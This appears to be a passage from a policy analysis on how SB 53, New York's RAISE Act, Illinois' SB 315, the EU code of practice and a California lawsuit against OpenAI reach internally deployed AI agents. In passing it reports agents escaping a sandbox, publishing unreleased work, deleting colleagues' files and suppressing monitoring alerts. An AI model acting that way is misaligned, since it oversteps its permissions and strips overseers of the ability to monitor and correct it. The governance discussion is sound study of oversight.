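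On 16 October, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise companies to give agents as few privileges as possible, to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, and to use independent external auditors. They also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The long-running model's escape from its sandbox seems to qualify, even though it caused no real damage.

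### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) directly addresses internal use. According to Charnock and colleagues, a developer that assesses whether its own use of its frontier models could lead to a catastrophe must send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

This gives a public body regular information about models that may never be released. But the state receives the company's summary of its own assessment. A pause like the one OpenAI imposed on its long-running model could begin and end between two summaries. The duty also concerns catastrophic risk, so the summaries might never mention an agent that published unreleased work or deleted colleagues' files.

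OpenAI has a single process for its duties under SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. Its Frontier Governance Framework states that this process covers externally deployed models and "in some cases" internal ones, where the risk is that a model circumvents oversight. Some internal models could therefore fall outside the process, and an outsider cannot tell which ones from the framework's wording.

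*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California is implementing SB 53. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies are supposed to verify that evidence. A year after the law passed, verification still needed a lot of work. California still had to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their published safety frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. The report also recommends that the state strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

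New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 follow California's approach. The Illinois law also requires large developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit their compliance, a check that SB 53's quarterly summaries lack. The law's requirements include publishing a framework that describes how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them. If the framework is vague, an auditor will have little to check the company against, so the level of detail that Carnegie discusses matters here too.

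In the EU, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI models must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. A company could probably meet much of this duty with the usual kind of outside test, in which the evaluator never sees the monitoring records or the permissions of internal agents.

Laws that do not mention AI can also apply to internal use. Reuters reports that California is relying on consumer protection and public nuisance law in its suit against OpenAI, and is asking the court to make the company test and develop its models safely. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites internally deployed agents that suppressed monitoring alerts. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

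The state had first tried to get the records by subpoena. According to the complaint, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, which cites the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI sent mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has tested either account. The lawsuit gives the state another way to demand internal documents, because each side can require evidence from the other before trial.
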